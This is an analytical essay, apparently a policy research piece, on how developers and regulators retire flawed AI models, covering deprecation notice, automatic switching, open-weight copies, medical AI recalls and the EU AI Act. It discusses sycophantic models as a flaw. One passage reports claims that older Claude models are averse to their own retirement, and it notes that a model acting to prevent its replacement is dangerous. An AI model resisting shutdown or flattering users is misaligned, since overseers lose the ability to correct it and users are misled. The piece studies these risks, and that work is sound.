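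This convergence isn't necessarily harmful. On tasks with a correct answer, people made smaller errors after talking to the chatbot, so at least some of them were learning. When the researchers instructed the chatbot to be more supportive, it no longer had a clear effect on how far apart people's choices were. A sycophantic model may therefore confirm each person's existing opinion while doing less to make everyone's opinions alike. The experiment couldn't test the rest of the loop, because no later model learned from the participants' choices.

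The results of such an experiment would imply long-term lock-in only if people went on trusting models after their errors became known, and later models learned mainly from text that earlier models had influenced. New evidence, rival sources and deliberate corrections by developers would also all have to be too weak to stop the errors from passing to later models.

*AGI and Lock-In* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it possible to preserve an institution's values for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. AGI is AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work that people can. Human institutions drift because their members die and successors interpret the rules differently. An institution run by AI could store a detailed record of its values, keep many copies and test every new system against the originals.

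Copying can be extremely reliable. Suppose an institution keeps three copies of a record, each with a one in 1,000 chance of an error at a given place. If the errors are independent and the institution always uses the majority version, the chance of a wrong result is about three in a million, and regular repairs can keep it that low. But a majority vote can't correct an error that all the copies share, such as when every system misreads an instruction in the same way.

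Finnveden and colleagues argue that such lock-in would be feasible, not that it will happen. It would require AGI and a way to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals that people give them. The institution would also need enough economic and military power to defeat any rival, and there would have to be no outside force, such as an alien civilisation, strong enough to disrupt it.

Their institution could replace its AI systems every few months, as today's developers do, without losing its values, because those would be kept in records and in tests that each new system must pass. Flaws in current models recur without any such protection. No one checks that new models are still sycophantic, and a developer that learned how to remove sycophancy would be free to do so.

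## Retiring flawed models that the developer hosts

A developer can end a hosted model's service for every customer at once, but retiring all models sooner would not by itself reduce the share of models in service that are flawed. That share is f·Lf / [f·Lf + (1 − f)·Lg], where f is the flawed share of launches, and Lf and Lg are the service lives of flawed and sound models. It stays the same if developers halve both service lives. It falls only if a smaller share of new models is flawed or if developers shorten the service lives of flawed models relative to sound ones.

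### Why targeting matters more than speed

If a fifth of launches are flawed, and developers retire flawed models after 3 months and sound ones after 12, the flawed share of models in service is 0.6/(0.6 + 9.6), or about 6%.

Retiring only flawed models early also costs customers much less than retiring every model early. A deployment that keeps each model until its shutdown and then moves to a randomly chosen successor switches once a year if every model lasts 12 months. It switches about 1.2 times a year if flawed models last 3 months and the rest still last 12, and four times a year if all models last 3 months. At $40,000 a switch, the travel agency's cost in the earlier example, targeted retirement adds about $7,000 a year and cuts the time spent on flawed models by more than two thirds. Retiring every model after 3 months adds $120,000 a year without reducing that time.

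Developers' stated reasons for retiring models have little to do with flaws. Anthropic says it retires models to free capacity for new releases. In an email quoted in the forum thread *Deprecation notice* (2026), OpenAI said it was deprecating 29 models "to improve reliability and simplify model selection". These reasons apply as much to sound old models as to flawed ones, so current practice is closer to retiring all models at the same rate than to retiring flawed ones sooner.

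Targeting flawed models for retirement requires somebody to find the flaw, and its effect also depends on how long the model keeps running afterwards. Suppose that every model serves for at most 12 months, that a fifth of newly launched models have one serious flaw, and that the developer announces a model's retirement as soon as anyone finds its flaw. The table shows the share of models in service that are flawed.

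| Notice before shutdown | People find flaws at 5% a month | People find flaws at 30% a month |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 6.3% |
| 2 months | 17.1% | 9.7% |
| 6 months | 18.9% | 15.5% |

At the slower rate, 55% of flawed models reach their ordinary retirement date before anyone finds the flaw, so even instant retirement achieves little. At the faster rate, giving six months' notice removes about two thirds of the benefit of instant retirement. A developer that wants fewer flawed models in service therefore needs both better testing and shorter notice for serious flaws.

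### Retirement dates fixed at launch

Google used to set a retirement date when it launched a model. In May 2025, Google's *Model versions and lifecycle* listed February 5, 2026 as the retirement date for Gemini 2.0 Flash, exactly one year after its launch. A fixed date ends service even if customers are reluctant to leave. If they would otherwise keep flawed models for 24 months and sound ones for 12, retiring every model at 12 months lowers the flawed share of models in use from 33% to 20%, which is the flawed share of models launched. A fixed term can't lower the share further, because it is the same for flawed and sound models.

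Retirement dates tend to slip. Gemini 2.0 Flash ran until June 1, 2026, almost four months later than scheduled. In the forum thread *Clarification on Stable Replacement Models*, a customer facing a June 17, 2026 deadline asked Google which stable models would replace Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro, since the newer ones were still previews. Google's API ended up serving Gemini 2.5 Pro until December 1. In September, Google Cloud postponed the retirement of an image model from October 2026 to March 2027.

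By May 2026, Google Cloud had changed its rule so that it announces a model's retirement date only after releasing the next stable version. This avoids stranding customers, but a flawed model with no successor has no end date. Under this rule, a shortage of potential replacements does lengthen a hosted model's service, as the first step of the turnover-bias argument requires, although the shortage comes from Google's research schedule, not from anything the old model does.

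Anthropic instead publishes the earliest date on which it might retire a model. That date passed for Claude Haiku 4.5 in October 2026, and the model was still active in December. An earliest date protects customers from hasty retirements but does nothing to remove a flawed model. A developer could publish both an earliest and a latest retirement date, and allow earlier retirement for serious flaws.

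### Thresholds for early retirement

OpenAI allows itself to retire a model early for safety or compliance reasons. In August 2026, it promised to give as much notice as reasonably possible in such cases. Neither that promise nor the current policy specifies how bad a flaw has to be to justify early retirement.

A developer could commit in advance to retiring a flawed model, for example by promising to shut it down within two weeks if it gives dangerous medical advice in more than one test conversation in 1,000. The main advantage is that the developer decides before it faces angry customers. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without such a rule, it gave way to complaints within about a day.

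The test has to include enough conversations to separate acceptable models from flawed ones. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 conversations and retires the model if two or more fail. A model with a true rate of 0.5 failures per 1,000 would still have a 9% chance of being retired early, and one with a rate of 2 per 1,000 would have a 41% chance of staying in service. With 10,000 conversations and a threshold of 11 failures, both error rates fall to between 1% and 1.5%.

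A severity rating without a deadline may achieve nothing. Przymus and colleagues found that official severity scores in the Linux kernel had almost no relation to the speed of repair. But a binding deadline gives a developer a reason not to look for flaws, because it must withdraw a profitable model once it confirms one. Outside testers would therefore need access to the model and the right to publish what they find.

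Other remedies can also be quicker than early retirement. OpenAI reversed GPT-4o's sycophantic update in about 24 hours and later moved sensitive conversations to another model. A good rule would require developers to take such measures immediately and use the notice period to replace the model permanently.

### How much notice customers get

| Developer | Notice it promises | Recent cases | Requests after the end date |
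|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months for general models, 3 for specialised variants and image models, as little as 2 weeks for previews | GPT-5.1: 6 months. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1: 3 months | Fail |
| Anthropic | At least 60 days | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 61 days. Claude Opus 4.5: 60 days | Fail |
| Google (Gemini API) | No general minimum in its release notes | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 29 days. Gemini 4 Argon: 14 days | Go to a newer model |

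OpenAI now gives more notice before retiring a model than it did in its early days. Its older list of retirements shows that it announced the end of its Codex programming models on March 20, 2023 and shut them down three days later. Anthropic gave about six months' notice for Claude 2 and Claude Opus 3, but has given only 60 to 62 days for every retirement announced since December 2025.

Google's notice period has shortened fastest. Customers had 103 days to leave Gemini 2.0 Flash, but Google first mentioned the rerouting of Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.7 Flash in its release notes on the day it began. Google's statements about Gemini 2.5 were also hard to plan around. On September 18 it wrote that it had not deprecated these models and would serve them until further notice, but it deprecated two of them 45 days later, according to its announcements on Releasebot.

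The January 14, 2027 shutdown of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 has produced a more formal complaint. On October 30, a developer started a thread on OpenAI's forum about the shutdown coming "without required notice". OpenAI had announced the shutdown on October 14, giving users three months' notice instead of six. Two weeks earlier, it had given users of GPT-5.1 the full six months.

The complaint is fair unless OpenAI acted for safety or compliance reasons. If it did, it should tell customers, because they might want to stop using the models immediately rather than on the last day. When a short deadline is unexplained, customers have less time to switch and don't know whether they are at risk.

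How much notice customers need depends on how they use a model. According to GitHub's *Upcoming deprecation of GPT-4.1* (2026), customers of its programming assistant, Copilot, didn't need to do anything to remove the model, though some administrators might have to enable an alternative. GitHub gave them less than four weeks' notice. OpenAI's own API, whose customers may have built whole products around GPT-4.1, will serve the model for about seven months longer.

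Retirement notices also have to be accurate and reach the right people. OpenAI's email about the 29 models listed one that the company had already shut down and, at first, an embedding model that it didn't intend to retire. Anthropic emails customers of its own API but tells customers on cloud platforms to check the retirement dates themselves.

An automatic check would help projects that nobody is watching. In the first half of 2026, a user on OpenAI's forum asked the company to make shutdown dates available through the API. By November, OpenAI had added a machine-readable field, which a chatbot's owner could use to trigger an alarm 90 days before a shutdown. Kim's finding that most projects switched only after the shutdown suggests that many owners don't act on emails, so developers could also schedule brief outages before the final date. A ten-minute outage in October would alert an owner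 with far less disruption than a permanent one in January.

### Switching customers automatically

Customers can't postpone a switch that the developer makes for them. Web browsers give some idea of how much this matters. In *Why Silent Updates Boost Security* (2009), Thomas Duebendorfer and Stefan Frei used Google's server logs to measure how quickly people updated four browsers. Three weeks after a new version appeared, 97% of Chrome users had it, compared with 85% for Firefox, 53% for Safari and 24% for Opera. Chrome updated itself without asking, while Opera users had to install the new version themselves.

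Browser users differ in other ways, and Duebendorfer worked for Google, which makes Chrome. But Nappa, Johnson and colleagues (2015) reached a similar conclusion in *The Attack of the Clones*, which followed 1,593 vulnerabilities in ten programs on 8.4 million computers. Programs with automatic updates had significantly shorter median times to repair. For the typical vulnerability, at most 14% of the affected computers had been repaired by the time an attack method became public.

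Automatic switching is riskier for AI models than for browsers. A browser update usually leaves web pages looking the same, but a new model can change every answer and break software. When Google began sending requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash, it warned of changes to how the model calls outside functions and how customers control its reasoning. Switching from Gemini 4 Argon to Gemini 4 Carbon requires no new code, and the price per token is the same, but Carbon may use more tokens on hard tasks, so a customer who does nothing could get slower answers and a higher bill.

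Flaws spread as quickly as repairs, but a developer can limit the damage by moving customers in stages. The model in the earlier example failed dangerously about 1,000 times a day. If the developer first moved only 1% of conversations to it, it would fail about ten times a day, which may be enough for the developer to notice the problem.

Customers also need to be able to return to the old version, so the developer has to keep it running for a while. OpenAI could undo its April 2025 update because the previous version of GPT-4o was still available. Gemini 3.7 Flash became unavailable on the day Google rerouted requests for it, so any customer whose product suffered couldn't return to it.

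Moving names, which customers choose to use, are a gentler method, but they have to move far enough. Google Cloud's list of automatically updated names shows gemini-2.0-flash referring to the first stable version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, and gemini-2.5-pro referring only to itself. These names can give customers repairs within a generation but don't move them to the next one. In the Gemini API, by contrast, gemini-flash-latest switched from a preview of Gemini 3 Flash in January 2026 to Gemini 3.5 Flash in May.

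A reasonable default would be for new projects to use a model name that automatically points to the newest generation, while customers who have tested a particular version could pin it and switch any time before its shutdown. People who never think about their model would then still get updates. This default would not suit an application that nobody monitors but that must behave identically every day.

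### Closing old models to new customers

A developer can close a flawed model to new users while letting existing users keep it. In June 2024, OpenAI restricted several older models, including gpt-4-32k, to existing users. Google did the same with Gemini 2.5 in September 2026, and Google Cloud blocks new access to a model one month before retiring it.

Closing a model to new users places no burden on existing ones, but it works slowly. If 5% of the remaining deployments leave each month and no new ones are added, 54% are still there after a year. OpenAI closed gpt-4-0314 to new users in January 2024 and kept it running for existing ones until March 2026, over 26 months later. At the same 5% rate, about a quarter of the deployments would have remained at shutdown.

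OpenAI used a stricter version when it began to close its fine-tuning service. In May 2026 it stopped accepting organisations that had never fine-tuned a model. In July it also excluded those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days. If a developer applied such a rule to a flawed model, customers who left could not return, even if they had merely stopped paying attention. The rule would also exclude researchers who wanted to examine the model for the first time, unless they had separate access.

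Developers can also use prices to encourage people to leave an older model. VentureBeat reported in November 2025 that GPT-4o's input tokens cost more than those of the newer GPT-5.1. Customers were still protesting GPT-4o's shutdown a year later, so a moderate price difference doesn't persuade everyone to switch.

Raising the price of a flawed model is a weak way to reduce its use when the flaw is urgent. Demirer and colleagues estimate that use falls by slightly more than 1% when the price rises by 1%. At that rate, a developer would have to charge eight to ten times as much to reduce use by 90%, although this calculation goes far beyond the price differences they studied. A surcharge would also let the developer profit from its own defective product, at the expense of the customers who find it hardest to leave.

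A temporary discount on the replacement avoids that problem. Google sold Gemini 4 Carbon at half price for its first three weeks, but it offered the same discount on Argon, so the discount gave customers no reason to switch.

### Making it cheaper to switch

In the earlier example, the travel agency would gain $5,000 a month from a better model but delays for six months because switching costs $40,000. If switching cost $20,000, the agency should switch now, since it would gain $30,000 in the six months before the next model arrives. Lowering the switching cost therefore gets the agency to stop using a flawed model without forcing it.

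Most of the cost of switching comes from finding out what the new model does worse. The agency could keep a set of 300 real customer questions, with the answers it wants, and test every candidate on them. If the new model fails none of them, the agency can be 95% confident that the model would fail fewer than 1% of such questions. Reusing the set makes later tests cheaper. Some questions need to be run more than once because a model's answers vary.

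Few projects seem to do this, and OpenAI has made it slightly harder by closing its own testing service, Evals. Customers can no longer create new tests, and OpenAI advises them to move to another tool, Promptfoo. Some customers therefore have to rebuild their tests while changing models.

OpenAI also advises customers to send typical requests to both the old and new models and compare the answers, speed and cost before switching. This requires both models to be in service at once, so the length of the overlap matters as much as the length of the notice. Gemini 3.7 and 3.8 Flash overlapped for 36 days in the Gemini API. Claude Opus 4.5 and its recommended replacement, Opus 5.5, will have overlapped for about four months, twice as long as Anthropic's official notice.

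Google's migration guides list changes in settings and formats, so programmers can see what will break. Developers could publish a similar list of changes in behaviour, with examples of tasks that the old model completed and the new one fails. Each customer could then check the relevant examples first instead of searching for such failures themselves.

Developers can also train a new model to preserve the old one's correct answers. Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) do this in *MUSCLE* by adding a small trainable component, called a compatibility adapter, to the new model. The adapter learns to follow the old model where the new one goes wrong, and the new model elsewhere. This reduced negative flips by up to 40% when they updated Llama 1 to Llama 2.

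A reduction of that size can change a customer's decision. In the earlier example, a new model fixed 14 of 100 tasks, saving $10 each, but broke 4 others at a cost of $50 each, for a net loss of $60. If training prevented 40% of the new failures, their total cost would fall from $200 to $120, and switching would save $20.

However, 40% was the best result, not the average. A developer would also need to decide which of the old model's behaviours count as correct. If the developer uses a flattering model as a teacher and checks only factual accuracy, the new model may learn to flatter too. Compatibility training is therefore safest when the developer knows the old model's flaws and tests for them in the new one.

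### The case against haste

Every replacement is risky because people have had little time to find its flaws. If a fifth of new models are flawed, replacing a sound model has a 20% chance of making things worse, while replacing a flawed one has an 80% chance of improving them. Developers therefore have reason to retire models with known serious flaws and keep the others, provided they first test the replacement for the same flaw.

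A newer version can be worse at what a customer needs. In the thread about OpenAI's mass retirement, users objected to losing the March 2025 version of a text-to-speech model because, they said, the December version didn't follow instructions properly. OpenAI had planned to shut down the March version in July 2026, but the date in its November list is January 6, 2027. Whatever the reason for the delay, customers who depended on the March version had over five more months to use it.

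A bad update can also make people resist later ones. *Betrayed by Updates* (Vaniea, Rader and Wash, 2014), an interview study of ordinary Windows users, found that some stopped installing updates, including security updates, after one had changed their software in ways they disliked. A developer that forces a poor replacement on its customers may therefore find it harder to move them off a dangerous model later. Customers who can't refuse an update may leave the company instead. One user in the OpenAI thread planned to switch to Mistral, Chinese or open-source models, which OpenAI could not fix or withdraw.

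When a developer retires a model it hosts, researchers can no longer repeat their experiments on it. In October 2026, somebody on OpenAI's forum was looking for archived outputs and test data from gpt-3.5-turbo-0613, which OpenAI had retired two years earlier. Without the model, researchers can study only its old outputs. This also affects research on flaws, since the best way to tell whether new models are sounder than old ones is to give both the same test.

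Some users lose a model they value. OpenAI said it restored GPT-4o in 2025 partly because subscribers needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model. Other users had put a lot of work into their own fine-tuned versions.

Better controls could give users part of what they miss about a retired model. eWeek's *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and o4-Mini in ChatGPT* describes settings that let users make newer models friendlier, warmer or more enthusiastic. If a setting changes only the tone, users can have GPT-4o's warmth without its bad advice. But developers should check that a warmer model still corrects people's mistakes, or the setting will bring back the flaw.

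### The interests of the models, and what to preserve

Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* lists risks to AI safety and possible risks to the models' own welfare among the downsides of retirement. According to The Decoder, Anthropic remains uncertain whether Claude has any moral status but considers it worthwhile to record a model's preferences, and to take them into account when doing so takes few resources.

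In *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, written on behalf of the research lab Anima Labs, Starlight (2026) argues that many models, especially older Claude models, are strongly averse to their own retirement, and that retiring them anyway is disrespectful and could damage the alignment of future models. Newer models express much less aversion, which Starlight suspects is an unhealthy adaptation to how their developer treats them.

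This evidence is hard to interpret because a model's statements about its own end depend on its training. An aversion could reflect a real interest or the way people write about death. The statements also can't settle whether retirement harms a model if strong aversion counts as evidence of harm and weak aversion as evidence of hidden harm. The safety concern doesn't depend on that question, because a model that acts to prevent its own replacement is dangerous whether or not it feels anything.

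Preserving a model's weights answers several of these objections. Anthropic promises to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, and to interview each model when deprecating it. Keeping the weights makes retirement reversible, so the developer can bring the old model back if its replacement turns out to be worse, or if people later conclude that models have interests.

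Some OpenAI customers are unsure what happens to a model after the company retires it. In *Developer api/concern gpt-4*, a developer who accepts the end of GPT-4o asks whether OpenAI will keep or delete the weights, and whether anyone records how the model behaved. OpenAI could answer publicly with very little effort.

Stored weights are useful to researchers only if they can run them. Anthropic keeps Claude Opus 3 available after its retirement, but it has made no such commitment for later models, because its costs rise roughly in line with the number of models it serves. Access for approved researchers would be cheaper, since a developer could run an old model for one week a month instead of keeping it ready for everyone. OpenAI did something similar when it withdrew its Codex models from ordinary customers in March 2023 but kept one available to researchers. OpenAI lists a second shutdown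 date for that model in January 2024.

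## Retiring flawed models that others hold, and what the law can do

If Meta withdrew Llama 3.1, an open-weight model released in July 2024, downloaded copies would keep working because running them requires no contact with Meta. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that nobody can reverse an open-weight release across all existing copies.

The developer can publish a repaired version, but it helps only the people who install it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that a large share of applications are built on a few base models, so one unrepaired flaw can make many products fail in similar ways.

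Testing before release is more valuable for open-weight models than for hosted ones because their flaws can last longer. If a hosted model runs for three months after someone finds a serious flaw in it, and copies of an open-weight model with the same flaw run for five years on average, the flaw lasts 20 times as long in the open-weight model.

### What the developer and the hosts can still do

A developer can remove the model from its own download page, but other people's copies will stay online. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, studied five years of downloads from Hugging Face. In the year to August 2025, LM Studio Community, which repackages other developers' models, had the largest share of downloads of models less than a year old, at 16.4%. DeepSeek, the most popular original developer, had 9.6%.

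Delisting would still stop programs that download the weights each time they start, much as shutting down a hosted model stops the programs that call it. Programs with a saved copy would keep running.

Warnings are weaker than delisting. Kim cites earlier research on software libraries, which found that Java programmers largely ignored notices about outdated functions and never updated most of the code that used them. Suppose 1,000 deployments run a flawed open-weight model, and 300 of them download it at every start. Delisting the model stops those 300. If a tenth of the other 700 stop using it after a warning, 630 deployments still run the flawed model.

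A site like Hugging Face could at least put warnings where most people would see them. Longpre and colleagues found that 2,875 models, those that ranked among the 200 most downloaded in at least one week, account for 49.6% of all downloads. (Hugging Face (2026) gives the same percentage for just 200 models, apparently by mistake.)

A licence could end a company's right to use a version after a safety notice. This might persuade a large company with lawyers to stop using it, but the developer has to include the term before release, and Laufer and colleagues found that licences tend to loosen as people adapt models. Neither licences nor warnings will persuade people who want the flaw. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

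Pressure on hosting companies works best for very large models. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, and few people own computers that can run it. If the main hosts dropped it, most of its users would have to move. But in *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three quarters of downloads, and many of these run on a single good computer.

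Users may switch to a safer successor without any pressure, particularly if it runs on the same hardware and accepts the same prompts. People who use open models through a marketplace can switch quickly. In Lambert and Brand's OpenRouter data, Llama models' share of open-model tokens fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August.

### What download counts miss

People and programs kept downloading Llama models after the models had disappeared from the OpenRouter data. Total downloads rose from 323.7 million in September 2025 to 476 million in March 2026.

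Neither figure shows how many people still use Llama. OpenRouter gave the researchers data on only the ten most-used open models each month, so "none" means no Llama model made the top ten. The download figure may be too high, because Lambert and Brand stopped removing unusual spikes from their data in August 2025.

Download counts also measure use poorly. A test program that fetches a model 100 times a day adds 100 downloads a day, while a hospital that downloads a model once and runs it for three years adds only one. Longpre and colleagues found that raw counts exaggerate the use of models from before 2023, because old software keeps loading them automatically. For example, the tests for vLLM, a program for running language models, download the small model OPT-125M.

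To correct for this, they counted one download per user per day and, when measuring popularity, only downloads within a year of a model's creation. This removes a lot of automatic traffic, but it also removes every real user of an older model. The corrected figures are therefore better for identifying popular new models, but they can't be used to find out how many people keep superseded ones.

Old models dominate the uncorrected counts. theCUBE Research, summarising figures for seven months of 2026, reports that no model published that year reached the top 25. The embedding model all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which is years old, had about 1.55 billion downloads. It may be adequate for the simple searches people use it for, so its age is not evidence of a flaw.

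Program code gives better evidence of whether developers replace their models. Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Models Become Dependencies*, compared successive releases of 323 open-source projects that use open models. Only 406 of 2,814 releases, or 14%, changed which models a project used, about a third of the rate for software libraries. Developers mostly added models without removing old ones, so models accumulate, as stability-based sorting predicts. Sometimes they added a model only to test another, so a model's name in the code doesn't prove that anyone relies on its answers.

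### Recalls of medical AI

Records are better for medical devices, because manufacturers must report recalls. In the United States, a recall can mean removal, a repair or new instructions, so a recalled device often stays in use.

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, examined 950 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared for sale. They found 182 recalls of 60 devices, counting each combination of device and recall number, and 109 of these recalls involved diagnostic or measurement errors. When the study ended in November 2024, 108 recalls were still open, 20 of them after more than three years. The manufacturer may have repaired many units before the FDA closes a recall, so an open recall doesn't prove that every unit still has the fault.

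Most devices had no recall, and the risk was highest in the first year, when about 3.4% were recalled. It fell to about 1.6% a year over the next two years and about 0.9% a year over the two after that. Clark and colleagues found the reverse for software vulnerabilities, which have a "honeymoon" of low risk at first. Devices may be recalled early because doctors notice wrong measurements in their ordinary work.

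*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that 43 of 903 devices had been recalled. The median time from approval to recall was 458 days. This probably underestimates how long flaws take to surface, because the newest devices had not been on sale long enough to have a late recall. Few devices left the market altogether.

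Both studies suggest that testing on patients before sale would help. In Ren and colleagues' data, manufacturers recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one. The link was much less certain after the researchers adjusted for other differences between devices. Lee, Kramer and colleagues made a similar adjustment and still found that devices without reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall.

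### The sepsis model that hospitals kept

Recall records don't include models that hospitals keep using even though a better version exists. The best-documented case is a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, which makes hospital records software, released it in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals used it to alert staff.

Outside researchers then tested how well the model separated patients who would develop sepsis from those who wouldn't. The usual measure is the chance that it scores a patient from the first group higher than one from the second, so random guessing gets 50%. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, the results ranged from 47% to 83%.

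Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems and found the new one better at every site on every measure. The new version scored 82% to 92%, and the old one 65% to 84%. When both were set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, the new version flagged 4 to 8 patients for each one who had sepsis, and the old version flagged 7 to 14.

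Many hospitals kept using version 1 of Epic's sepsis model after version 2 came out. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, cite Epic's figures for May 2025, when 125 health care organisations used version 1 and 78 used version 2. By August, according to Wong and colleagues, 95 used version 2 and more than 100 still used version 1. If 17 more organisations switched every three months, the last would leave version 1 in 2027 at the earliest, more than four years after version 2 came out.

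These hospitals had a better replacement from the same company, so a shortage of replacements can't explain the delay. The work of switching explains part of it. Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals, had to match its own records to the model's inputs and train version 2 on about 250,000 past visits. Before deciding whether to use the model, it ran it for five and a half months without showing doctors the scores. The four hospital systems in Wong and colleagues' study, which all had version 1 already, began using version 2 between nine months and two years after its release.

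Some of this work was necessary. To catch 60% of cases, the University of Michigan needed to flag patients who scored 14 or more, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia needed a threshold of 37. If Emory had copied Michigan's threshold, its staff would have had far more false alarms. The comparison doesn't show how well version 2 would have done without local training, because all four health systems had trained it on their own patients' data.

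### When a repair needs its own approval

FDA clearance can also delay changes to a medical device's model. If a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, the manufacturer usually has to apply again before selling the changed version.

Suppose a scanner's model misreads one scan in 1,000, and hospitals run 100,000 scans a month. A five-month review of the repair then allows 500 more errors. Suppose also that the repair might introduce a new flaw that the review would catch, but that would otherwise cause 2,000 errors before anyone noticed. If the chance of such a flaw is 10%, the review prevents 200 errors on average and does more harm than good. If the chance is 30%, the review prevents 600 on average and is worth the wait.

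Section 515C of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in December 2022, lets manufacturers avoid some of these delays. A manufacturer can ask the FDA to approve a *predetermined change control plan* together with the device. In guidance for AI devices, the FDA asks for a description of the planned changes, the tests that each change must pass, and an assessment of the risks. Once the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

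For instance, a plan might allow a manufacturer to retrain its model on scans from new hospitals, provided the new version still finds at least 95% of tumours in a fixed test set. In the scanner example, this would avoid the five months of review but not the time needed for testing and installation. The plan covers only the changes it describes, so it helps most with flaws the manufacturer could foresee. The plan also doesn't oblige a hospital to install the update.

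Most AI medical devices reach the US market through the 510(k) route, which requires them to be "substantially equivalent" to an earlier device. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* warns that gaps in evidence can pass down a chain of such comparisons. A second device can enter the market by resembling a first that nobody tested on patients, and a third by resembling the second. Faster updates would not fix a weakness that all three share.

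### Withdrawal and recall under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act gives authorities some powers that developers of open weights lack. The Act distinguishes *withdrawal*, which stops further supply of an AI system, from *recall*, which means having it returned, taken out of service or disabled.

Under Article 20 of the EU AI Act, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. High-risk systems include many medical devices and systems that screen job applicants. If a national authority finds a violation, Article 79 lets it order the same measures and set a deadline of at most 15 working days.

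Such an order can go to the organisation that uses the system as well as the company that made it. An authority could therefore tell an employer to stop using a hiring system built on a flawed open-weight model, which the model's developer could not do. But the authority would first have to know that the employer uses such a system, and there is no central record of who uses open-weight models.

Providers don't yet have the duties in Article 20, because the EU delayed them with an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* dates the law to July 24, 2026, with effect from July 27. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems will now apply from December 2, 2027, instead of August 2, 2026. For AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, they will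 apply from August 2, 2028. Meanwhile, medical devices remain subject to the EU's separate recall rules.

The amendments did not delay the European Commission's powers over general-purpose models such as GPT-5 or Llama. Since August 2, 2026, Article 93 has allowed the Commission to ask a provider to meet its obligations under the Act, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that ignores such a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

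The European Commission's powers under the AI Act come close to letting it shut down a hosted model. With an open-weight model, it can make the developer take down the download page, but fining the developer won't recover copies people have already downloaded. The Act reserves "systemic risk" for the most capable models and for large-scale harm, so the Commission would find it easier to act against a model that helps people build weapons than against one that flatters its users.

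### Exemptions for what is already in use

New safety rules usually spare existing products for a while, and some of the AI Act's exemptions have no end date.

| Already on the market | Cut-off date | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | Comply by August 2, 2027 |
| Systems that generate text, images, audio or video | August 2, 2026 | Mark their output as AI-generated by December 2, 2026 |
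| Stand-alone high-risk systems | December 2, 2027 | Nothing, unless the design changes significantly |
| High-risk systems inside regulated products | August 2, 2028 | Nothing, unless the design changes significantly |
| High-risk systems for public authorities | As for other high-risk systems | Comply by August 2, 2030 |

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, five days after the cut-off for general-purpose models, so the obligations applied immediately. GPT-4o was already on the market, so OpenAI has until August 2027 to bring it into compliance. OpenAI plans to shut down the last versions of GPT-4o in January 2027, so it will probably never have to. Llama 3.1 has the same deadline but no shutdown date.

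The exemption for generated content is much shorter, at four months. According to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, systems on the market before August 2, 2026 had until December 2 to start marking their output, while new systems had to do so from August.

High-risk systems get the most generous treatment. The amendments clarify that if at least one unit of a system is lawfully on the market before the cut-off, the provider can keep selling units of the same type and model afterwards. The exemption therefore covers new copies of an old design as well as those customers already own. Because the cut-off moved with the deadline, companies also have 16 more months to launch stand-alone systems that will be exempt.

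Suppose a company launches a hiring system in 2027 that wrongly rejects some qualified people. A thorough repair would cost €50,000. If the repair counts as a significant change in design, the company would also have to pay, say, €300,000 to bring the whole system into line with the Act. It can avoid both costs by not fixing the flaw. A competitor that launches a fairer system in 2028 has to pay for compliance from the start and may have to charge more.

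One can reasonably argue for exempting existing systems. Without an exemption, a hospital or small company could lose a useful product if the manufacturer decided that compliance was too expensive. Laws against discrimination also apply to old hiring systems regardless of the exemption. But an exemption that ends only with a significant change discourages the repairs that a flawed system needs. A fixed end date, like the one for public authorities, would avoid this. Lawmakers could also let a provider repair a documented flaw without losing the exemption.

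### Liability for harm

The EU's new Product Liability Directive could make it more expensive to leave a flaw unfixed. It lets people claim compensation for injuries from defective products without proving negligence, and treats software as a product. It will apply to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. The recent amendments to the AI Act didn't change that date, and the wider package of digital reforms doesn't seem to either, since White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* lists privacy, cybersecurity and data laws among the package's other targets but not product liability.

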